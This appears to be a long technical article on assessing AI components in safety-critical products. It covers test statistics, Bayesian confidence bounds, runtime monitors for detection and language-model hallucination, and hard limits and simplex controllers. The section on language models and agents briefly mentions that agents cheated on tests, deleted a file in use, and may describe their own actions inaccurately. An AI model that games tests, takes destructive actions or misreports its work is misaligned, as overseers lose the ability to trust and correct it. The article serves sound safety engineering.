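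Pai defends the random model as a way to set requirements, not to verify them, and wants engineers to test the finished system on real, correlated image sequences. This is sound as long as they also test whether the system meets the requirement for the whole approach. A detector that meets only the per-image requirement could still exceed the permitted failure rate many times over, as the faded signs show.

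### What a test result supports

Even a well-designed test leaves uncertainty about the true failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper 95% bound on p is therefore about 1%, because a detector with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

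| Test result | Estimated failure rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 20 trials | 0% | about 14% |
| 0 failures in 300 trials | 0% | about 1% |
| 5 failures in 500 trials | 1% | about 2.1% |
| 4 failures in 20 trials | 20% | about 40% |

These bounds are one-sided because a safety assessor mainly wants to know how high the failure rate could be. The usual two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper end (about 2.3% for 5 failures in 500), so it is worth checking which kind a maker has used.

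Measuring a rate precisely takes more trials than showing that it is below a generous limit. Pai calculates that a developer needs 26,393 independent images to know the sign detector's miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most one chance in 1,000 of a larger error. The formula is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the tolerance (0.012) and δ the accepted chance of exceeding it (0.001). Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images. The formula is pessimistic because it makes no assumption about the size of the miss rate. For a miss rate near 10%, the common normal approximation gives about 6,800 images, though these must still be independent and representative of real use.

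### Why 500 frames are not 500 trials

Developers often take test images from videos because it is cheap. Ten videos with 50 frames each supply 500 images, but each video may show only one child in one garden in one kind of light. If the detector fails on a child in a green coat, it may fail on nearly all 50 frames of that video.

If the detector makes no mistakes on 500 independent images, the upper bound is about 0.6%. If each video really counts as a single trial, there have been only ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%. The truth usually lies somewhere between, and survey statisticians estimate it with the formula

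effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of frames, m the number of frames per video, and ρ the correlation between the results of frames in the same video. With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 frames are worth about 20 independent trials. More frames per video would hardly help, whereas ten new videos would double the evidence.

The results of consecutive tests can also be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes a second unknown in its model, the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. An assessor who ignores this possible correlation may treat a long test without failures in one set of conditions as stronger evidence than it is.

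In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a monitor that can override an automated car's plans. They count each decision by the monitor, rather than each camera image, as one trial, and still call the assumption that trials are independent "only approximate, at best". A tester also needs to know whether each decision was right. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the simulation may be wrong.

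### The mower's miss rate

The maker of the fictional mower tests the person detector with child-sized dummies. In each trial, the mower approaches one dummy once, with the dummy in a new position, against a new background and in new clothes. In these invented results, the detector misses the dummy in 5 of 500 daylight trials (1%) and 4 of 20 trials at dusk (20%).

Adding the trials together gives 9 misses in 520, or 1.7%. This is the wrong figure for the risk assessment, because only 4% of the trials took place at dusk, whereas the maker expects one real encounter in ten to happen then. Weighted by actual use, the miss rate is

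0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.9% + 2.0% = 2.9%.

Dusk accounts for 10% of the encounters but 69% of the misses. The dusk encounters belong in the total because use at dusk is foreseeable. The 2.9% is the rate of misses, not injuries, because the bump stop and the guard may still protect the child.

Further work would help most at dusk. Halving the daylight miss rate would reduce the total to only about 2.5%, while halving the dusk rate would reduce it to 1.9%. Most of the uncertainty also comes from dusk. If the true dusk rate were at its upper bound of 40%, the total would be 4.9%. With 200 dusk trials and 40 misses, the estimated dusk rate would still be 20%, but its upper bound would fall to about 25%.

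The share of encounters at dusk is also an estimate. If it were two in ten, the same detector would have an overall miss rate of 4.8%. To estimate this share, the maker needs records of when customers run their mowers and when children are in the garden. Incident reports and tests with dummies don't provide this information.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

The rule of three also shows how much testing a very low failure rate requires. A company needs about 3 million hours of driving without a severe accident to show that an automated car has no more than one per million hours. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years. For one accident in 10 million hours, the upper end of the range that Oboril and colleagues consider, the same fleet would need 34 years. A single accident during the test would increase the required driving by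 more than half.

Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, likewise conclude that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. The company would also be updating the software during the years of testing. Strictly speaking, hours driven on an earlier version count as evidence about the new one only if engineers can show that the new version is at least as safe.

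*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining confidence in critical software, which makes evidence from operation more important. Confidence in a learned model therefore has to rely more on testing than confidence in conventional software does, even though testing cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates for either.

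Testers can learn more from each trial by concentrating on difficult conditions, in simulation or on a test track, and then weighting the results by how often those conditions occur. The mower calculation does this on a small scale. But the estimate is accurate only if the weights are, and a simulator may not reproduce the glare or dirt that interferes with a real camera. The estimate also leaves out conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

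### Assuming that the failure happens

If nobody can defend a failure rate, the assessor can assume that the AI fails and check whether the rest of the product keeps people safe. This sets the second factor in the formula for injuries to 1. People often cite the medical software standard IEC 62304 for this rule, but its current wording is narrower.

The 2006 edition required makers to assume a probability of 100% if software that did not behave as specified could cause a hazard. The 2015 version replaced this with the sentence "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1", which applies only when makers determine the software's safety class. Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical-device makers, explains that makers may use more realistic probabilities when they estimate risk. In July 2026, the institute said that the second edition, which will replace the 2015 version,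 might not appear until 2029, and that an earlier draft had kept the sentence.

The consultancy Johner Institute objects to always assuming a 100% probability of failure, because hardly any stand-alone software would then pass a risk assessment. For example, if a program were assumed to always display the wrong medicine, its risk would almost never be acceptable, even if nurses noticed many of the errors. Johner Institute suggests that makers can assume at most one failure in 100 uses for new software if they followed good practice in developing it and their tests covered nearly all of its code.

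That figure should not be applied to a learned model. Running nearly all the code is a demanding test for conventional software with many branches, but a neural network may run almost all of its code on a single image. It could therefore pass the test without being able to recognise children.

Assuming that the AI will fail works well when a simple, independent safeguard provides most of the protection. For example, if a gate's pressure-sensitive edge is enough on its own, the risk assessment doesn't need the exact miss rate of the gate's camera. The assumption is too strict when the AI is the main protection, because a bad detector and a very good one would get the same score.

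### Using ranges

An assessor who has some evidence can use a range instead of a single number, as medical-device practice allows. ISO (2020), the general guidance on risk management for medical devices, includes a clause on risks whose probability cannot be estimated. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* explains that exact figures are often unavailable, so experts may sort probabilities and severities into levels instead.

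For the mower, 4 misses in 20 dusk trials are compatible with a true miss rate from about 7% to 40%. If the daylight rate is 1%, the overall miss rate is between 1.6% and 4.9%. If the maker would decide the same way at both ends of this range, it does not need a better estimate. If the low end would be tolerable and the high end would not, the maker should do more tests or plan for the high end. Ranges also fit the broad probability bands that many risk-scoring methods use.

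Experts can be wrong about a range, particularly if they choose it without data. Even a range as wide as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 may miss a true rate of 1 in 10. The assessor should therefore record which tests or comparable products support each end of the range. Separate ranges for misses and false alarms also help, because the two can cause different injuries. *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* recommends assessing medical classifiers by their types of error and the impact of each.

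### Conservative Bayesian bounds

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with other evidence, such as a careful development process or experience with a similar product. The assessor expresses that evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, then updates it with the test results. However, nobody can justify every detail of a prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements from the assessor, for example that they are 90% confident the failure rate meets the design target. Many priors are consistent with such a statement. The method uses the prior that gives the least confidence after the tests, and the assessor claims only that much confidence.

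Let a be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target t, and let b be the higher rate that the product must stay below. After n independent trials without a failure, the lowest justifiable confidence is

a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

In this worst case, a good product only just meets the target and a bad one has a failure rate only just above b, so the two are as hard to tell apart as possible. An assessor who is initially 90% confident that the product meets a target of 1 in 10,000 needs about 830 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The rule of three would require about 3,000.

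The reduction in trials comes from the assessor's initial confidence. If the assessor starts at 50% confidence, the method requires about 3,270 clean trials. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing the initial figure on independent tests, the quality of development and comparable systems, using a formal procedure for questioning experts. An initial confidence of 90% may be hard to defend for a model with no comparable predecessor.

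A single failure during the test can reduce confidence in a monitor to zero. In one of Salako and Muhammad's scenarios, an assessor is 95% confident that a monitor is good when it fails once. The assessor knows whether the error was a miss or a false alarm, but has set a minimum only for the overall failure rate. Under the worst-case prior, a good monitor never makes that type of error, so this failure means the monitor can't be good, and no number of later successes can restore confidence.

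An assessor who knew only that some failure had occurred could regain confidence after enough trials without failures. Less detailed records would therefore lead to a more favourable conclusion, which Salako and Muhammad warn can be dangerously optimistic. They show that an assessor with detailed records can also regain confidence if they can justify a minimum rate for each type of error. For a product like the mower, the log should at least distinguish failures to detect people from false alarms.

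### Language models and agents

People can give a language model almost any task in almost any words, whereas a pedestrian detector has only one task. An agent built on a language model may also take different steps each time it runs. The failure rate of a language model or agent therefore depends heavily on the prompt, the task and the model version.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The study ran each task five times under the same conditions. It also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%.

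One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Researchers who used this measure found only modest consistency even in the newest models, although they had turned off random word choice wherever the models allowed it. Most agents coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when the same instruction was phrased differently.

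Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. These results come from two sets of tasks, each tested with one software set-up, so another set-up might do better or worse. Models released since mid-2026 may be more reliable.

Consistency matters to an assessor because two agents with the same 80% success rate can need different tests. One might fail every time on the same 20 tasks out of 100, so running each task once would reveal all of its failures. The other might fail one run in five on every task. It would have only a 33% chance of passing a given task five times in a row, so the assessor couldn't conclude from one successful run that the next would succeed.

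However, repeating tasks does not replace testing a variety of them. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 results, but results from the same task are not independent. An agent that completed all 26 tasks every time could still fail on up to about 11% of similar tasks, by the same 95% bound as before. The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of them. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those 24 tasks, the measured accuracy of the same agents rose significantly.

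A new model version can also make an estimate obsolete. In Gray Swan's tests, cheating rates changed between successive Claude Opus models. An assessor should record the exact model version, instructions and tools behind each estimate, and repeat the test when any of them changes. The tasks should come from the product's own use, and each should be run several times and in several wordings.

Official guidance offers little help with these measurements. ISO's June 2026 specification on machine learning in medical devices excludes devices that use language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). Even for the models it covers, it mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting drift without explaining how to set them, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026).

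The acceptable failure rate depends on who checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. As a hypothetical example, if such an agent handled 1,000 refunds a month, about 100 would go wrong. An employee who caught nine in ten of these errors would reduce that to about 10, but only if they kept checking as carefully after months of mostly correct refunds.

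## Detecting a malfunction while the product is running

Tests before sale can't find every failure, and a person who checks an AI's work may become less careful over time. Many products therefore have a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs alongside the AI and raises an alarm or triggers a safe response if it detects a problem. It may examine the AI's inputs, its outputs, the hardware or the values inside the model. A monitor can fail by missing a malfunction or by raising an alarm when the AI is right.

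### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an AI malfunctions in 1 decision in 1,000. Its monitor catches 95% of the malfunctions and wrongly flags 2% of the good decisions. In 100,000 decisions, that gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good decisions | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are right, or about 4.5%. In general,

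share of alarms that are right = r·c / (r·c + (1 − r)·f),

where r is the malfunction rate, c the share of malfunctions caught and f the share of good decisions wrongly flagged. Good decisions outnumber malfunctions by 999 to 1, so 2% of them is far more than 95% of the malfunctions. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

If a warehouse robot makes 1,000 such decisions a day and stops at every alarm, it will stop about 21 times a day, 20 of them because of false alarms. That may be acceptable for a robot that could crush someone, but few people would keep a vacuum cleaner that stopped that often.

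More than 95% of the alarms are false, so the person who has to respond to them learns to ignore the monitor. That person also has little chance of noticing the malfunctions that the monitor misses, because there is only about one in every 20,000 decisions. Adelard points out that operators of AI systems may have to diagnose faults as they emerge, which takes more skill than acknowledging a warning light.

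One remedy is to act only after two alarms in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent, about 69% of these double alarms would be right, and the monitor would still catch 90% of malfunctions. But errors in successive images tend to cluster, so the real improvement is smaller. Waiting for a second alarm also leaves the product less time to stop.

### Operating limits, hardware and timing

The simplest monitors compare a measurement with a fixed limit. A light sensor can show that it is too dark for the camera, and a satellite receiver can show that a car has left the roads its maker approved. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a monitor for an AI that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. It accepts an image only if the aircraft's position is suitable, for example within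 3 nautical miles of the runway and 4 degrees of its centre line. Engineers can read and verify rules like these much more easily than they can a learned monitor.

A monitor can only enforce limits on conditions that the product measures. The runway system's operating limits also excluded fog and rain, but the data contained no weather information, so the monitor couldn't check for either. The AI can also be wrong while operating within its limits.

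Hardware and timing checks detect different problems. A watchdog timer stops or restarts the product if the software fails to send a regular signal. A checksum (a number calculated from stored data) can reveal that a memory fault has changed the model's weights, and a comparison of successive images can reveal a frozen camera. These checks need few resources and work well against many random failures, but they can't detect a wrong answer that the model produces on time and on working hardware.

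### Inputs unlike the training data

Learned models often do worse on inputs that differ from their training data, so a monitor can look for unfamiliar inputs. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. One common method uses the model's features, the list of numbers into which a neural network turns an image before choosing a label. Developers calculate the average features μ_c of the training images in each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. For a new image with features z, the monitor calculates

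D(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ

and raises an alarm if D is above a chosen threshold. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. With a single feature, it is the squared number of standard deviations between the image and the nearest class average.

The method fails if the network turns familiar and unfamiliar images into similar features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The monitor's AUROC, which here is the chance that a random dog image gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar image, was 0.537. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that would have marked the dogs as unfamiliar.

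Larger models learn more features, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real monitor has. Even with the largest model, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of images was below 95%, where 100% is perfect.

Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would miss some wrong outputs, because a network can also get familiar inputs wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that made no mistakes. In most of the tests with new kinds of object, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It generally missed more when the unfamiliar images were instead blurred,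 brightened, pixelated or manipulated by an attacker.

The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the researchers included. In a product that mostly receives familiar inputs, a larger share of the errors could occur on those inputs, and the detector would miss all of those errors.

A monitor that rejects every unfamiliar input would also reject many correct outputs. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened images, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. Rejecting all of these images as unfamiliar would discard four right answers for every wrong one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) therefore defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

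### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers give each possible label a probability, and the highest one is the model's confidence. A monitor can reject any output whose confidence is below a threshold. The confidence can be taken literally only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that outputs with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. To check this, testers sort N outputs into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

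ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in group b. In an invented example, a model makes 800 decisions with 99% confidence and gets 98% of them right, and 200 with 70% confidence and gets 50% right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048, or about 5 percentage points, although the model is 20 points overconfident in the group where a warning matters most.

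A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful monitor. If a model is right 99% of the time and reports 99% confidence for every output, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't be used to tell which outputs are wrong. A model that is well calibrated in the test laboratory may also be poorly calibrated in a customer's home.

Confidence also does not reliably reveal unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass, and on average more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed too. A model trained only on cars and trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. Conversely, a familiar photograph that shows several objects can produce low confidence because more than one label is correct.

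Developers sometimes train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects only doubt about which familiar label applies. With enough training data, the models could all give the same wrong label to an unfamiliar input. In an experiment with a related method, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as training data increased.

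### Implausible outputs and disagreeing channels

Some wrong outputs break a rule that engineers can write down. For example, a pedestrian cannot move ten metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, and a refund should not exceed the price paid. For object detectors, Dario and colleagues describe checks on the position and shape of objects, and on whether objects vanish and reappear. Software can also check whether anyone is using a file before an agent deletes it, which would have prevented the deletion in Gray Swan's test.

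Writing these rules takes expert knowledge of each application, and the rules miss errors that look plausible. For example, they would not catch a detector that labels a motionless pedestrian as a lamp post in every image, because its outputs are consistent.

A second source of information, or channel, can reveal such an error. If a car's radar reports an object 10 metres ahead and the camera system reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. With only two channels, the monitor can't determine which, so it has to assume the worse case or hand over control. A third channel allows a majority vote. The channels must have different weaknesses. Low sun, for example, can blind two identical cameras at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

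### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor together on a small object detector. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The detector failed their strict standard for locating a runway on about 20% of the test images. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, visual complexity and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The third rejected outputs when the detector's internal values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

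The percentages below follow from their published rates.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Model's internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The three monitors together caught half the errors, but they did so by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The first two monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors, and only the third was clearly more selective.

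The first two are still useful. An operating-limit monitor keeps the AI within the conditions for which its maker has evidence, even if it would often be right outside them. The input monitor did much better when the researchers corrupted the images. At the strongest level of noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected every image.

Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so better ones probably exist. But they conclude that monitors like these reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use. In a product that made fewer errors, an even larger share of the alarms would be false. If the AI were wrong on only one image in 1,000 and the third monitor kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one alarm in 400 would flag a real error.

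### Robots that follow instructions

Newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Because the owner can ask for almost anything, developers can't train a separate monitor for each task. *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that works across tasks by reading the robot model's internal values. The monitor is a small neural network that was trained on successful and failed attempts at some tasks, then tested on different tasks.

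In simulation, the best version of the monitor reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on the new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Measures based on the model's confidence in its own outputs scored 0.54 to 0.62. The monitor also worked on a real robot arm, in tests with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. It added less than a millisecond to each decision.

*SAFE* sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past runs to limit false alarms. In simplified form, it works as follows:

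1. Collect successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Calculate the average failure score at each moment of a run.
3. For each run, find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeded that average.
4. Choose a margin that only a small share α of the runs exceeded, such as 5%.
5. In use, raise an alarm when the score exceeds the average for that moment plus the margin.

If future runs resemble the collected ones, no more than about 5% of successful runs will cause a false alarm. In practice, future runs often differ. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found that adding clutter, changing the lighting or rewording the instructions made thresholds unreliable. They improved the monitor by using such altered runs to train it and to set the threshold.

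On a real robot, the change raised the monitor's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 for one robot model and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so the improved monitor beat this simple rule only for the second model. The rule scores well because more than half of the test runs failed, which would not be true of a product fit for sale.

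Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, asked whether acting on an alarm does any good. They saved simulated robots' states during a task, so that they could return to the same moment and try different responses. They also calculated the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and restarting is still cheaper than ignoring the monitor. In simplified notation,

f* = [p / (1 − p)] · d · S / K,

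where p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures caught, S the cost saved by stopping a failing run early and K the extra cost of a false alarm.

They measured losses in resets, where one reset is the loss from starting again. In one set of runs, 13.7% failed, and a monitor that checked for lack of progress caught 88% of the failures. Each failure it caught saved only 0.09 resets because the alarm usually came late, while each false alarm wasted 1.24. The monitor was therefore worth using only if its false-alarm rate was below about 1%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Even for a monitor that detected every failure immediately, the limit would be only 2.0% to 3.3%.

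The limit is so low partly because failed runs in these simulations only ran out of time and broke nothing. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and an alarm always prevented that damage, the limit in this example would rise from 1% to about 11%. For a hazard that could injure someone, many more false alarms would be worth accepting. The assessor should put the losses from the product's own failures and false alarms into the formula instead of reusing the 2% to 3%.

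### Language models

A language model may be fluent and confident when its answer is wrong. One way to detect this is to ask the same question several times, since invented details tend to vary between answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning, because comparing only the words would exaggerate the variation. For example, "30 days" and "about a month" can mean the same thing. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can check.

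*HalluScan* (2026) gives a version of the calculation that needs only the text of the answers. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k.

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers the same question about returns ten times. If all ten answers give 30 days, H is 0. If six give 30 days, three give 60 and one gives 14, H is about 0.90. The monitor can then withhold the answer or pass the question to an employee.

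Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers to each question. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a similar measure that didn't group answers by meaning. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the shop's chatbot learned an outdated policy, all ten answers may say 60 days, and H is again 0. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Semantic Energy* that, in some question sets, nearly half of the answers were wrong even when all the samples agreed. Their method instead uses the raw scores that the model calculates before turning them into probabilities. For two models and two question sets, this raised the AUROC from 0.70–0.77 to 0.75–0.81. When all the samples agreed,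 their method scored 0.59 to 0.67, while semantic entropy can do no better than chance. A monitor with such a score still misses many confident errors or raises many false alarms.

Another problem is that ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that need less computing and aim to provide a similar signal. Makers who buy access to a model through the internet often can't see its internal values, so they may use a second model to calculate how unlikely the answer is. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which can differ from the first's.

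Checking answers against sources can catch an error that the chatbot makes consistently. The shop can require the chatbot to base its answer on the current returns policy, and have software compare the two before the customer sees the answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends a similar approach in medicine, where a model answers from approved documents and refuses to answer if they contain no evidence. This works only if the documents are correct and the software finds the right passage. An answer can also cite a real document that doesn't support it, so the software has to compare the content as well as confirm that the source exists.

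A separate output classifier is a model that reads each answer or planned action and labels it, for example as medical advice or as an attempt to delete data. It can work with any language model because it needs only the output. It is better at recognising forbidden types of content than at detecting factual errors, since a wrong medicine dose may look like a correct one. A classifier for agents should receive the planned action rather than the agent's description of it, which may be inaccurate.

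### Testing a monitor

A monitor needs its own test, on data that was not used to train it or set its threshold. Dario and colleagues took a similar precaution with the runway detector, keeping all images of a given runway in either the training or the validation set. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set several monitors to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new data, the monitor that checked for lack of progress had a false alarm rate of about 7%, and one that used the robot model's internal values had an average rate of 26.5%.

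The tester needs a sample of malfunctions to measure the monitor's catch rate and a sample of good decisions to measure its false-alarm rate. The monitor must catch 59 independent malfunctions without missing one to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 95% of malfunctions. If 1 in 1,000 decisions is a malfunction, the tester would need about 59,000 decisions to find that many. It is quicker to cause malfunctions deliberately, by smearing the lens, freezing the image or giving a chatbot an outdated document. The false-alarm rate should be measured in ordinary use, where 3,000 independent good decisions without an alarm would show that it is below about 0.1%. The tester can then put both rates and the product's expected malfunction rate into the alarm formula.

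It also helps to compare the monitor with a trivial rule. In the *RESCUE* simulations, every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, while successful runs were generally shorter, so a score that just counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. The AUROC of the monitor that checked for lack of progress fell from 0.98 to 0.64 when only the early part of each run was considered. The high figure had come largely from the length of the runs, which doesn't help a product that needs a warning early enough to act on it.

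### Shared blind spots

Makers often train the monitor on the same data as the AI because they already have it. If the data contains no children in fancy dress, the AI may miss such a child and the monitor may not flag anything unusual. A monitor that reads the AI's internal values also can't use information that the AI has discarded. This is why the monitor in Li and colleagues' experiment could hardly distinguish dogs from cats.

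On runway images corrupted with the strongest level of noise, the monitor that read the detector's internal values caught only 6% of the errors, yet rejected 46% of the correct outputs. On ordinary images, it had been the most selective of the three monitors. The noise disturbed both the detector and the values that this monitor relied on. The input monitor was not affected in this way because it measured the image directly.

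A maker can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor different training data, a different type of sensor or rules that don't depend on learning. The tester should then measure the monitor on the cases that the AI gets wrong. In an invented example, an AI misses 100 of 10,000 people, and its monitor misses 500 of the same 10,000. The monitor finds 95% of people overall, but if it also misses 60 of the 100 people the AI missed, it catches only 40% of the AI's errors.

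## Limiting the harm when the AI is wrong

Even a good monitor misses some of the AI's errors, and an alarm only helps if something acts on it. The rest of the product therefore has to limit the harm a wrong output can cause. In its report on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC prefers an architecture that stays safe when a failure occurs over one that relies only on a better model.

### The order of preference

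The usual order of risk reduction also applies to AI. The best measure is to remove the AI's power to cause the harm. For example, a toy robot with a weak enough motor can't crush a finger, whatever its camera system gets wrong. The next best is an independent limit, such as a pressure-sensitive edge that stops a gate when the camera has missed someone. Warnings and human supervision come last because they depend on someone paying attention at the right moment.

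According to Adelard, a maker can justify an AI component by arguing that the product can tolerate any failure of the AI, that other safeguards prevent the harm, or that the AI reduces other risks by more than it adds. A maker can use a different argument for each hazard.

To test the first argument, an assessor can imagine replacing the AI with a random number generator. If the product would still be safe, its safety doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. Adelard points out that the maker of a product that passes this test should still justify using AI by showing that it works better than a conventional component.

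### Hard limits

A hard limit caps force, speed, dose or spending, regardless of the AI's output. It should sit between the model and whatever carries out the command, and be built from ordinary software, electronics or mechanical parts. Adelard's examples include software that cuts off any value above a maximum and a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow.

Limiting speed is particularly effective because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. A 40 kg delivery robot has 80 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second and 20 joules at 1 metre per second.

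A cap on single commands may not be enough. Suppose a pump may deliver at most 4 mg of a medicine per hour, and the patient can safely receive 30 mg a day. An AI that requests the maximum every hour would deliver 96 mg a day without exceeding the hourly limit, so the pump also needs a daily limit. Settings that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. In a greenhouse, full heating may be harmless with the vents open but kill the plants with them closed. Adelard therefore requires the maker to show that every combination within the limits is safe.

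### A simple controller that can overrule the AI

A cap on commands works poorly for products with momentum, because a robot takes time to stop after it receives a command for zero speed. A common solution, called a simplex architecture, combines a complex controller that does the job well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A switch gives control to the simple controller when the complex one is about to take the product outside its safe region. In a related design, called doer and checker, the checker only approves or rejects what the complex controller proposes, and a rejection triggers a safe response.

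The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. For a robot moving at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

In an invented example, the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, starts braking after a delay of 0.3 seconds, and slows at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.6 metres before braking and 1.0 metre while braking, so it needs 1.6 metres to stop. This takes 1.3 seconds, during which someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers almost 2 metres. The checker therefore has to trigger the brakes when the person is still about 3.6 metres away.

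ISO/IEC describes a general form of this calculation, called a barrier function. It defines a set of states that the product cannot leave while the conventional controller is in charge, even under the worst inputs the engineers considered. This set is usually smaller than necessary, because the method does not steer the product back towards safer states.

Engineers can verify a checker like this because it uses only a few measurements, but it can fail if those measurements are wrong. If the distance comes from the same camera model that steers the robot, the checker will also miss any person the model misses. Measuring the distance with a laser scanner or an ultrasonic sensor would avoid this dependence.

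*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar division for cars, in which a monitor that engineers can verify checks the complex AI for silent failures and puts the car in a safe state when it detects one. The paper presents this as a way to meet the main functional safety standard for car electronics. However, proving that a monitor applies its rules correctly doesn't show that the rules catch most of the dangerous errors. Together, the three monitors on runway images caught only about half of the detector's errors.

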